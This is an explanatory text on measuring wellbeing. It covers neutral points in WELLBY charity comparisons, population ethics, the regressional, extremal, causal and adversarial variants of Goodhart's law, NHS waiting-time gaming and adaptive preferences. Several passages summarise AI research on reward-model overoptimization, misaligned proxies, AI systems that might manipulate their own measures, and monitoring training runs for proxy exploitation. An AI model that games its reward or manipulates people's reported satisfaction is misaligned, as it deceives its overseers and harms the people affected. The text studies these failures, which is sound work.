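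Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight survey estimates, converting them to a 0 to 10 scale where necessary:

| What researchers asked about | People surveyed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The point at which life stops being worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
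| Trading length of life against quality | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| Being as satisfied as dissatisfied | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

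The average of the eight is 2.82, but it mixes answers to different questions. Without the two highest, which come from questions about balance and acceptability, the average falls to about 1.9. Most of the samples are also tiny, and only one comes from the kind of country where malaria charities work.

*Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, by Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, describes the pilot survey that produced both British estimates, 1.26 and 5.30. Almost 70% of participants put the balance between satisfaction and dissatisfaction at exactly 5, while nearly half of those asked said life would stop being worth living only at 0. Many people therefore seem to think a dissatisfying life can still be worth living. They may expect to enjoy much of such a life, or assume the low score would be temporary. They may also feel it is wrong to call any life not worth living. The researchers doubt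 that 1.26 is the true neutral point.

Where the neutral point lies depends on what wellbeing is, so a bigger survey would not settle it. For a hedonist, a life becomes worth extending when happiness outweighs unhappiness, which suggests a neutral point of 5 on a happiness scale. Dupret and Plant suggest that if wellbeing is a person's own judgement of their life, people may be entitled to choose their own neutral points. *Global life satisfaction distribution*, an online analysis, also accepts that the neutral point varies between countries and people, but has to assume a value to estimate how many people have bad lives.

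### How the neutral point changes a charity ranking

Plant and colleagues compared malaria nets from the Against Malaria Foundation with StrongMinds' therapy. They assumed that preventing a death costs $3,000 and gives someone 50 more years at an average score of 4.95. With a neutral point of 0, nets produced 90 WELLBYs per $1,000 and therapy 77. With a neutral point of 5, saving a life had slightly negative value, so all the benefit of nets came from preventing grief and raising later incomes. Therapy was then more than ten times as cost-effective as nets.

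On those figures, nets won only if the neutral point was below 1. With the Happier Lives Institute's later figure of about 40 for therapy and the same estimate for nets, nets would win if the neutral point was below about 3, which is close to the survey average. The institute has revised other estimates too, so this isn't a current ranking, but it shows that a plausible change in either number could reverse the decision. Dupret and Plant sensibly recommend showing results for a range of neutral points.

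The value of saving a life also depends on how bad it is to die at different ages. On the simplest view, death is bad because of the good years it takes away, so the youngest lose most. Another view gives less weight to the deaths of young children because they have weaker psychological connections to their future selves. In one illustration, saving a five-year-old who would live another 65 years is worth all 65 years if those connections are complete at age 5, but about 12 if they aren't complete until age 25. This matters for malaria because 58% of the people it kills are under five. A third view, from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, holds that death isn't bad at all for the person who dies.

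### When the number of people changes

Some policies affect how many people exist as well as how well they live. The Happier Lives Institute treats it as a separate question whether to count only people alive now or also people who might exist in future.

An average can rise without anyone's life improving. If Mira dies or moves abroad, the average rises from 5.67 to 7, more than either X or Y would achieve. Counting only some people is an obvious way to manipulate a score, so defenders of averages can fix the list of people in advance and give anyone who dies the neutral score from then on. Mira's death would then lower the average if the neutral point were 2, but raise both the average and the total if it were 5, because her score of 3 would count as a loss for every year she lived.

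Averages also give odd results when a new person joins the group. Someone who would rate their life at 5.5 would lower the group's average of 5.67, even if they were glad to be alive and made nobody else worse off.

Totals have the opposite problem. With a neutral point of 2, a thousand people at 8 produce 6,000 WELLBYs a year, while 61,000 people at 2.1 produce 6,100, so a program that maximised the total would choose the larger population, whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers accept it, pointing out that each of those lives is good for the person living it, and that we may be imagining lives much worse than these.

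One way to avoid it is to count a new life as an improvement only above some higher critical level. If that level is 3, the small population scores 5,000 and the large one −54,900. But adding a person at 2.5 then counts as a loss, even though their life is good for them.

Giving priority to the worse off makes the problem more severe. If we add up the square roots of each person's points above neutral, it takes fewer than 8,000 people at 2.1 to outweigh the thousand at 8, compared with just over 60,000 under a simple total.

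### Who gets the money

Even when the population is fixed, maximising a total can direct most of the money to a few people. Suppose every £1,000 raises Lea's score by 0.3 and Mira's by 0.1, however much each has already received. Maximising the total then means giving Lea every pound until she reaches 10, the top of the scale. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that has no such limit and so would receive everything. Even with the limit, a large group of people like Lea could use up the budget.

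Adding up the square roots of people's scores wouldn't help Mira here, because the first £1,000 would raise the total by 0.053 if it went to Lea and by 0.029 if it went to Mira. Under maximin, Mira would come first, but the whole budget could go on her with little result if almost nothing raised her score.

Lea may benefit no more than Mira and just use more of the scale. A program trained on past surveys to find the people whose scores respond most to spending would still favour people like Lea.

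Errors shared by a whole country can do even more harm. Suppose people in two countries have equally good lives, which they would all rate at 4 if they used the scale in the same way, but people in the second country answer 3 out of modesty. £1 million can buy 1,000 extra years of life in the first country or 1,500 in the second. With a neutral point of 2, an official would expect 2,000 WELLBYs from the first and 1,500 from the second, and would fund the first. The true figure for the second is 3,000, so the one-point error loses a third of the good the money could have done.

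If the money were spent on improving lives instead, the same error would cancel out of a total but would favour the second country under a prioritarian rule. With square roots, a half-point improvement there would count for about 14% more than the same improvement in the first country, even though people in both started equally well off.

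## Why a good measure can become a bad target

Picking options with inflated scores is only one of the ways a measure can stop tracking wellbeing once people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Each way needs a different remedy.

### From Goodhart to Strathern

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that prices have long risen in step with the amount of money in certain bank accounts, so it limits those accounts to keep prices down. People move their money into accounts that the limit doesn't cover, and the official figure stops moving with prices.

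According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart described a tendency, but Strathern's more memorable version, taken literally, means that no target ever works. Yet a runner who measures her fitness by her five-kilometre time can make that time her target, and she will usually get fitter.

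*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

### Selecting for luck

The regressional mechanism needs nothing more than random error. Suppose

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *M* is a programme's score, *G* is its true effect on wellbeing and *ξ* (xi) is the error. An official who picks the highest *M* is selecting partly for a high *G* and partly for a lucky *ξ*. If the two are independent and follow normal distributions, and we measure everything from the average, then

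expected *G* = *M* × Var(*G*) ÷ (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely values spread. If true effects and errors have equal variance, the fraction is one half. We should therefore expect an option that scores 4 above average to be only 2 above average in truth. The errors still average zero across all the options, but not among the winners.

If every score is equally noisy, the official will be disappointed but will still have made the best choice available. But when some scores are noisier than others, the programme with the highest score may not be the best choice. Suppose a small pilot study gives one programme a score of 4, with an error variance equal to the variance of the true effects, and a large trial gives another a score of 3, with a quarter of that error variance. The expected true effects are 4 × 1/2 = 2 and 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, so the official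 should choose the programme with the lower score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in designing AI agents, describes this as probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. An official who knows roughly how noisy each score is can shrink the scores towards the average before comparing them, as in the example.

### Beyond the tested range

Researchers usually test a measure on ordinary cases, so its link to the goal may break down in the extraordinary cases that an optimiser looks for. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal mechanism.

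HM Treasury's formula, in which life satisfaction rises by 1.96 times the logarithm of income, is almost a straight line near £30,000. An extra £1,000 adds about 0.065 points there. An analyst who had seen only incomes close to £30,000 might conclude that every extra £1,000 adds 0.065 points, however much a person already has. Suppose a charity has £300,000 to give to people on £30,000 a year:

| | Total gain on the straight line | Total gain on the logarithm |
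|---|---|---|
| £1,000 each for 300 people | 19.6 points | 19.3 points |
| £300,000 for one person | 19.6 points | 4.7 points |

The straight line is nearly right for the small gifts, but for the large one it predicts a rise of almost 20 points on a scale that stops at 10. Because it gives both plans the same score, a small saving on paperwork would make the single payment look better.

Here the analyst simplified a relationship that stayed the same, but in other cases the relationship itself changes. Suppose each extra weekly visit from a volunteer makes lonely pensioners more satisfied, up to three visits a week. A council that sets its volunteers a target for visits might end up sending someone twice a day, when the visits would be a nuisance. Surveying more pensioners who get one to three visits a week would not have revealed this, which is why extremal failures are harder to anticipate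 than failures caused by noise.

### Treating the symptom

A depression questionnaire may ask about sleep, because depressed people often sleep badly. A clinic that hands out sleeping pills will improve its patients' answers to that question. Better sleep is worth having, but a better answer is no longer a reliable sign that the depression has lifted, since it may only reflect the pill. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal, because it comes from intervening on part of the chain that connects the goal to the measure.

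The measure and the goal may also share a cause. Suppose volunteers are more satisfied with their lives than other people, but only because good health makes people both more satisfied and more likely to volunteer. A government that requires unemployed people to volunteer will then get more volunteers without raising satisfaction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI, where informative answers may tend to be long, but selecting for length alone doesn't make answers better.

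Randomised trials can expose both mistakes, provided researchers measure something besides the target. But they may miss a third causal failure, in which using the policy on a large scale changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who puts so many windmills in a windy area that they slow the wind. Similarly, a training certificate might help a hundred people in a trial find work because few other applicants have one. If the government then gives everybody the certificate, it stops being an advantage, even though the trial's result was correct.

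### When other people respond

According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term adversarial for failures like this, in which other people with their own aims respond to the measure.

A measure can become a bad target without anyone lying. If a government pays clinics for every patient whose depression score falls below a cutoff, the clinics can earn most by accepting people who are just above it and turning away the severely ill. Here the payment creates the incentive, but some organisations already have one. For example, a drug company would profit from getting its medicine into one of NICE's favoured categories.

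In the 1970s the social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators: the more officials rely on one for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Testing a measure in advance can't rule this out, because nobody has much reason to game it before it becomes a target. It can pass every test and fail soon afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* likewise warns that its own findings may no longer hold once AI systems are capable of manipulating the measure.

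### What the measure leaves out

A measure can also fail without noise or gaming if it omits something that competes for the same resources. Suppose a town has ten units of money to split between raising incomes (*x*) and running parks and community centres (*y*). True welfare is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less than the unit before. The town's official measure counts only *x*.

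| Incomes (*x*, the proxy) | Parks and centres (*y*) | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises at every step, while true welfare rises and then falls. Moving the first unit from *y* to *x* adds 0.41 to welfare through higher incomes and subtracts 0.17 through lost parks. Moving the last unit adds 0.16 and subtracts 1. Researchers who evaluated the policy halfway through would find that the proxy and true welfare had risen together, and might recommend continuing it.

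Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. An optimiser maximises a fixed proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, which is why the town ends with no parks. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

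The main theorem concerns how bad the result can get. Name any level of welfare, however low. The optimiser will eventually push welfare down to that level or below, provided that two conditions hold:

- An omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- Changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level *u*, the feasible states with welfare of at least *u* form a compact set.)

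Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the second condition. Without it, unlimited loss is no longer guaranteed, because some proxy could rise as far as possible while welfare kept returning to an acceptable level.

The town shows why the first condition matters. Spending on parks can't fall below zero, so welfare can't fall below 3.16. If true welfare were ln *x* + ln *y* instead, it would fall without limit as *y* approached zero. The square root is a reasonable model for parks, which people can live without, but the logarithm is more realistic for drinking water.

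The theorem assumes that the optimiser never stops and that nobody revises the proxy, so it doesn't imply that every incomplete target is already doing harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a model of a content recommendation website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, but their proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total welfare rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level.

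### Rare, enormous errors

The noise example assumed normal errors, which are hardly ever many times larger than usual. Height is similar, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult. Statisticians say that such quantities have light tails. Wealth has a heavy tail, because some people are thousands of times richer than average.

Suppose an official ranks 1,000 programmes whose true benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 1 point. The scores are correct, except that a coding mistake adds 5 points to each of ten randomly chosen programmes.

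| Programmes the official funds | Average true benefit |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Top 500 | 0.75 |
| Top 100 | 0.91 |
| Top 20 | 0.75 |
| Top 10 | 0.50 |

Funding only programmes with high scores helps up to a point. But the ten highest-scoring programmes are the ten whose scores contain mistakes, so funding only those does no more good per programme than choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends on whether the error or the true goal has the heavier tail. If both are normally distributed, choosing higher scores keeps improving the goal, although the correlation between score and goal among the top options slowly fades. If the goal is limited, as in the table, and the error has a heavy tail, the goal first improves and then falls back to the average of an unselected option. But if the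 goal's tail is sufficiently heavier than the error's, the options with the highest scores really are exceptional. For example, if a few charities did hundreds of times as much good as the rest, picking the top scorer would work well.

In the harmful cases, a high overall correlation is little reassurance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit of selecting no smaller a share of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about half the options. Picking only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, far higher than any measure of wellbeing achieves. But the limit can be much too strict. In one of their examples, it would have allowed an official to keep one option in 256, but selection did no harm until it was closer to one in four million.

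The 0 to 10 scale limits the error in a single life satisfaction answer, but the error in an estimate of WELLBYs per $1,000 can be enormous because researchers multiply several uncertain figures to get it. If the size of the effect, its duration and the number of people reached per dollar are each double their true values, the estimate is eight times too high. Charity evaluators who compare hundreds of such estimates therefore have more reason to distrust the highest ones than a statistics office has to distrust a national average.

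### Strong, weak and benign forms

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes by what happens as someone insists on ever higher scores:

| Form of the law | What happens to the true goal |
|---|---|
| None | It rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative among the top options |
| Benign | It still rises to its maximum, but the score becomes less and less informative |
| Weak | It stays below its maximum |
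| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

The noise example is benign. The programmes with coding mistakes are a weak case, and the town's budget is a strong one, because 3.16 is the lowest welfare that any split of the ten units can produce. In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead used "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it does harm, so the coding mistakes would count as strong by their definition.

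The 2025 work also drops the assumption that errors are unrelated to the truth. For normal distributions, with *c* as the covariance between goal and error (how far they move together), the noise formula becomes

expected *G* = *M* × (Var(*G*) + *c*) ÷ (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*) + 2*c*)

If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is always positive, so higher scores still mean better options on average. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. Suppose the worst programmes exaggerate their results the most, which makes *c* negative. With variances of 1 for the goal and 4 for the error, and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. We should then expect a programme that scores 4 above average to be 1 below average on the goal.

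Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. The goal then falls to its minimum, and faster when the error's tail is lighter. An official therefore needs to know how large the rare errors are and whether they occur mostly among bad options.

### When aiming at a proxy is harmless

Optimising a proxy does little harm when the real differences between options are large and the proxy's errors are small and unrelated to those differences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in welfare if the optimiser holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly. But this requires knowing what the proxy omits.

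A proxy can also be safe for a while because it covers what people lack most. In a village without clean water, litres of clean water per person is a good target, even though it ignores schools and friendship. Once everyone has enough, a government that kept the same target would pump water that nobody needs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly prove that small improvements in a proxy are sure to improve welfare if the proxy consists of the attributes on which resources currently do the most good and the optimiser wastes nothing. The guarantee holds only near the starting point, because priorities change as people's needs are met.

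Simulations suggest that harm is common but far from universal. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated many small artificial decision problems, each with a true goal and a series of proxies that differed from it to varying degrees. Across 30,400 results, the true goal rose and then fell in 19.3%. That figure does not measure how often government targets fail, because it depends on the problems the researchers chose to generate. The more useful finding is that a decline was less likely the closer the proxy was to the true goal.

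### Life satisfaction as a government target

*National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* includes a passage that Miles Kimball and his colleagues left out of a published paper. They argue that even if life satisfaction is a good proxy for wellbeing today, it will stop being one as a policy target if it gives some parts of wellbeing less weight than people themselves do. Even a government acting in good faith will move its limited budget towards whatever raises the score most per pound, and therefore away from whatever the measure underweights. If the measure underweights the future, people abroad and what people buy with their incomes, the government may spend too little on education, foreign aid and income support.

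The town's budget can also illustrate a measure that underweights something without ignoring it. Let *x* now stand for spending on things that life satisfaction counts fully, such as mental health, and *y* for spending on things it counts at half their true weight, such as incomes. True welfare is still √*x* + √*y*, but measured satisfaction is √*x* + ½√*y*.

| | *x* | *y* | Measured satisfaction | True welfare |
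|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 5 | 5 | 3.35 | 4.47 |
| Maximise satisfaction | 8 | 2 | 3.54 | 4.24 |
| Maximise incomes alone | 0 | 10 | 1.58 | 3.16 |

A government that started from the best split and maximised satisfaction would report progress while making people worse off. By the end, an extra unit spent on incomes would do about twice as much good as one spent on mental health. Pursuing the target would therefore have made the measure's original error matter more than it did at the start.

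However, the loss is much smaller than if the government had maximised incomes alone. A government that focuses too much on income could therefore improve people's lives by switching to life satisfaction, even though that target is also flawed. Kimball and his colleagues' argument is better evidence against pursuing life satisfaction alone than against giving it more influence.

Supporters of life satisfaction can add that the question partly corrects itself. If incomes fall far enough, people will rate their lives lower, and the government will notice. This is a good reply for anything that affects the people who answer the survey, but not for effects on anyone else. Future generations can't complain about a neglected climate in this year's survey, and Kenyans affected by cuts to British aid don't answer a British survey. The measure gives these groups almost no weight, except where British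 respondents happen to care about them, and their position is closer to that of the parks.

Kimball and his colleagues conclude that a single-question measure is sure not to backfire as a target only if it can never rise while overall wellbeing falls. That standard is probably too high for any practical measure. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and others that, in the decision problems they study, no non-trivial proxy has such a guarantee. Governments therefore have to judge how far they can safely pursue a particular target.

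### Whether the breaking point can be found in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. They write about general-purpose AI, but their reasoning applies to any proxy for human wellbeing. The outcome of optimising a proxy depends on the error, the difference between the proxy and the true goal. Nobody can write down the true goal exactly, so nobody can calculate the error or know how heavy its tail is. Maier and colleagues consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default and conclude that developers should limit optimisation on principle.

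The proxy alone can't reveal the breaking point. In the town's first budget, incomes rise smoothly from 1 to 10, with no visible change at 5, where welfare peaks. But officials can still find a safe range if they know roughly how much parks matter. Suppose true welfare is √*x* + *k*√*y*, and officials can establish only that *k* is between ½ and 2. Welfare peaks at *x* = 10 ÷ (1 + *k*²), so the peak must be between 2 and 8. They can therefore raise *x* from 1 to 2 without passing it.

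Karwowski and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their decision problems. If someone can put an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from the true goal, they can calculate a stopping point that rules out a decline. The guarantee holds only if the limit is correct. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the type of problem, because it stops as soon as continuing might harm any goal within the limit. The town would also lose some of the possible gain. If *k* is really 1, stopping at 2 secures only about half of it.

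Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, go further and estimate a turning point without knowing which options are good. They study AI models that produce *n* answers to a problem, after which a scoring program picks one. Suppose correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more variable scores. The winner among a few answers will usually be correct, while the winner among thousands will probably be a wrong answer with a freakishly high score. If both sets of scores are normal, the turning point is roughly

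*n*\* = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Yano and colleagues estimate these quantities by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the higher curve belongs to the correct answers.

The estimated turning point can be very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point is about 7 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3 instead, it is about 260. A charity evaluator could try the same method on programmes that work and programmes that don't, but it would need to know that real programmes fall into two such groups and that the better group has the higher average score. Nobody can check a WELLBY estimate afterwards the way someone can check the answers to a mathematics problem.

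Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimiser pursuing a fixed proxy for outcomes causes disaster, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Their main result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is too pessimistic for wellbeing, because people who know that hunger is bad in one village know that it is bad in the next. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some moderate amount of optimisation with a suitable proxy does better than none, which they call Goldilocks' law, but the proof doesn't specify that amount.

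Noticing harm once it has begun may be easier than predicting it. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI training runs for signs that a model is exploiting its proxy. A method that used only the training program's own measure of error caught 38.3% of the runs going wrong. When the system also used a separate evaluation, 98.3% of its alarms were correct. For a government, the equivalent would be a second measure that it doesn't reward anyone for raising.

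Officials could also try to estimate how large the error in life satisfaction scores could be before they make them a target. Surveys that ask people both what they would choose and what would make them more satisfied, like the one Benjamin, Heffetz and Kimball ran, give a rough idea of how much the life satisfaction question underweights income. These surveys can't do this for future generations, whose choices nobody can observe.

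## Changing the answer or the person instead of the life

In most of the failures described so far, an optimiser exploits an error already in the measure. An optimiser can also create an error by changing the answers people give or the people themselves.

Ruth works in a shop, wants to be a nurse and rates her life at 5 out of 10. A council that wants more satisfied residents could help her train. It could also raise its average without improving her life, by changing one of four things:

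- how people answer, for example by asking about life satisfaction straight after a cheerful question
- the standard people judge by, for example by showing Ruth stories about people with much worse jobs, so that the same life seems like a 7
- what people want, for example by persuading Ruth to give up on nursing
- who counts, for example by leaving shop workers out of the survey

The table shows which of these changes can raise each kind of score, assuming that health scores come from a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D and capability scores come from observable facts, such as whether a girl can reach a school.

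| What changes | Health | Capabilities | Life satisfaction | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people answer | Yes | Not if inspectors check the facts | Yes | Yes in surveys, less in markets |
| The standard people judge by | Somewhat | No | Yes | Hardly |
| What people want | Hardly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A patient who has come to expect pain may tick "slight" where she once ticked "moderate". But her own preferences hardly affect her health score, because the weights are based on the public's preferences.

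Changing people's wants or standards does little to change a capability measure. If the measure records whether a girl's school has a teacher, persuading her that school is pointless won't affect the result, and neither will lowering her standards for her education. The ICECAP-A is less protected because it asks people to judge their own freedom.

Capability measures are as vulnerable as the others to a change in who is counted, because a rule for scoring each person doesn't determine which people go into the average. Suppose 80 adults in a district have each had ten years of schooling and 20 migrants have had none. The average is 8 years, but it rises to 8.9 if the survey misses half the migrants.

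### Moving the question

The blog post *Grist for Arnold's Mill* quotes a study in which the psychologist Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were unrelated when the happiness question came first (a correlation of −0.012), but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. An analyst who saw only the second group's answers might conclude that dating accounts for more than two fifths of the variation in happiness.

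Question order can distort estimates of what makes life go well. A housing charity that asked tenants about damp just before asking about life satisfaction would probably make damp look more important than it is.

The order of the questions can also change the average rating. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that Americans rated their lives lower after answering questions about politics. A question about the direction of the United States lowered ratings only among people who disapproved of where the country was going. Keeping the questions in the same order every year doesn't fully solve this, because the same political question will lower the average more in a year when more people are unhappy with the country.

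In April 2009 Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal life today. According to the World Happiness Report (2013), this removed more than 80% of the effect. But earlier questions don't always lower the answers. *How happy are you?* describes a large phone survey in Myanmar in which researchers randomly placed the happiness questions at the beginning or the end. People who were asked them at the end were 7 percentage points more likely to say they were happy.

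Even a small effect matters to a government with a target. If moving the question raised the average by 0.1 points among 50 million adults without changing anyone's life, the country would record 5 million extra WELLBYs a year. HM Treasury values each at £13,000, so the recorded gain would be worth £65 billion.

### Hospital waiting times

No government has yet rewarded officials for WELLBYs on that scale, but England has tried something similar with waiting times. From 2001 the government gave each NHS organisation an annual star rating that depended heavily on a few targets. Managers who missed them risked being publicly shamed and losing their jobs.

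*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that, in official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

Patients gave a less impressive account. In 2004/05 the official figures showed 96% of emergency patients getting through within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Some patients may have misjudged the time, so the gap doesn't measure cheating. Other evidence shows that staff did alter records and rearrange care to suit the clock:

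- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- Nine NHS trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the staff responsible were following incorrect procedures, but others seem to have manipulated the figures deliberately.

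Some of the distortion came from which patients the targets covered. The eight-minute target applied only to life-threatening emergencies, and the share of emergency calls that ambulance services put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. One major hospital met its target for eye patients' first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

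The targets also produced real improvements. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) treats England and Wales as a natural experiment, because before 2001 they had similar policies, hospital structures and resources. Afterwards they differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for admission, compared with 16% of patients on the list in Wales. OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want* summarises research by the economist Graham Cookson, who found that the English targets cut waiting times but worsened other measures of quality, such as readmission rates.

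Nobody knows how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. When inspectors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

The question of who counts still affects England's waiting list. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) gives a formula for cases that leave the list without a recorded treatment:

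unreported removals = list at start + new cases − completed cases − list at end

If the waiting list starts at 7.40 million cases, gains 1.70 million and completes 1.50 million, it should end at 7.60 million. If it ends at 7.36 million instead, 240,000 removals went unreported. In reality, unreported removals averaged about 245,000 a month, according to the Nuffield Trust (2025), a health think tank. It pointed out that the NHS was still treating fewer patients than doctors were referring.

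In Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, NHS England's head of statistics replies that such removals have made up about 15% of departures from the list for decades and are lower than before the pandemic. This is a good answer to the charge that the government invented the practice, though it doesn't show whether the removals were right. A hospital should remove a patient who has already had the operation elsewhere, but removing one who missed a letter shortens the list and leaves her untreated.

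The formula can't distinguish between these cases. According to a 2026 letter to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the government confirmed £32.5 million in payments for checking the list in 2025–26 but has no central record of how many cases were removed as a result.

### Pay that depends on a rating

When a salesperson's bonus depends on customer ratings, he can raise his score without serving anyone better. He can beg for a 10, or tell customers that a 10 just means "no complaints", which changes the standard. He can also keep the survey from angry customers. Suppose ten customers would give him a 10, five an 8 and five a 2. His average is 7.5, but it rises to 9.3 if the five angry customers don't get the survey.

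Pressure on staff can lead to fraud. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how the American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of a lasting relationship. Under intense pressure to sell more, employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The bank's measure came from sales records rather than opinions, so avoiding surveys doesn't remove the incentive to cheat.

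### When people are satisfied with less

A programme might lower Ruth's expectations until she sincerely rates the same life at 8 instead of 5. This is harder to condemn than falsifying a record.

For a hedonist, whether she is better off depends on how she feels from day to day. She is better off if she now enjoys her work and no longer lies awake wishing she were a nurse, whatever caused the change, but not if she feels the same as before and only gives a higher number.

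She is better off according to a theory that counts only her present desires, because she now wants the life she has. A theory that counts desires over her whole life must also include the years when she wanted to be a nurse, a wish that never came true. On an informed preference theory, her wellbeing depends on whether she would still be content if she knew about the nursing courses open to her and understood what the programme had done.

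An objective list theorist would say she has gained some enjoyment, if enjoyment is on the list, but no knowledge or achievement. She may be worse off if the programme misled her. Someone who thinks wellbeing is life satisfaction would say she has gained three points. The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds a more cautious version of this view, in which satisfaction counts only if the person is well informed and hasn't had her values manipulated.

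Lowering expectations can help. If a therapist helped a perfectionist who hates all her finished work to accept a lower standard, most people would call that an improvement. Her old standard was impossible to meet and made her miserable, and she chose therapy. Ruth's case is more like Sen's examples of adaptive preferences, because she could have become a nurse. If nursing were out of her reach, it would be more reasonable to help her want something else.

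A score can also miss a real improvement when standards rise. Prati and Senik cite a study of a New Zealand migration lottery, in which successful applicants had much higher incomes after moving but didn't report higher wellbeing. The researchers attributed this to rescaling. If they are right, an optimiser that learned from such scores would be rewarded for teaching people to expect less, but not for helping them move.

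### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine is the extreme case. Inside it, Ruth believes she is a nurse, enjoys every shift and would rate her life at 10. A hedonist would call this an excellent life, while a desire theorist would say her wish hasn't come true. She has no real patients or colleagues, so an objective list theorist would find very little of value besides her enjoyment. Her capability set is almost empty, because she can't do anything outside the machine.

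Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people didn't make. None of these counts against honestly persuading Ruth to enjoy her job in the shop, since she would still be living a real life and know what it was like.

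People may be reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the lives they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. Unless their real lives were terrible, only about half wanted to leave. This weakens the case against hedonism, but it also makes a system that maximises satisfaction more worrying. If it plugged people in against their will, many might later choose to stay, so their approval wouldn't show that it had been right to plug them in.

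### Whose preferences count when preferences change

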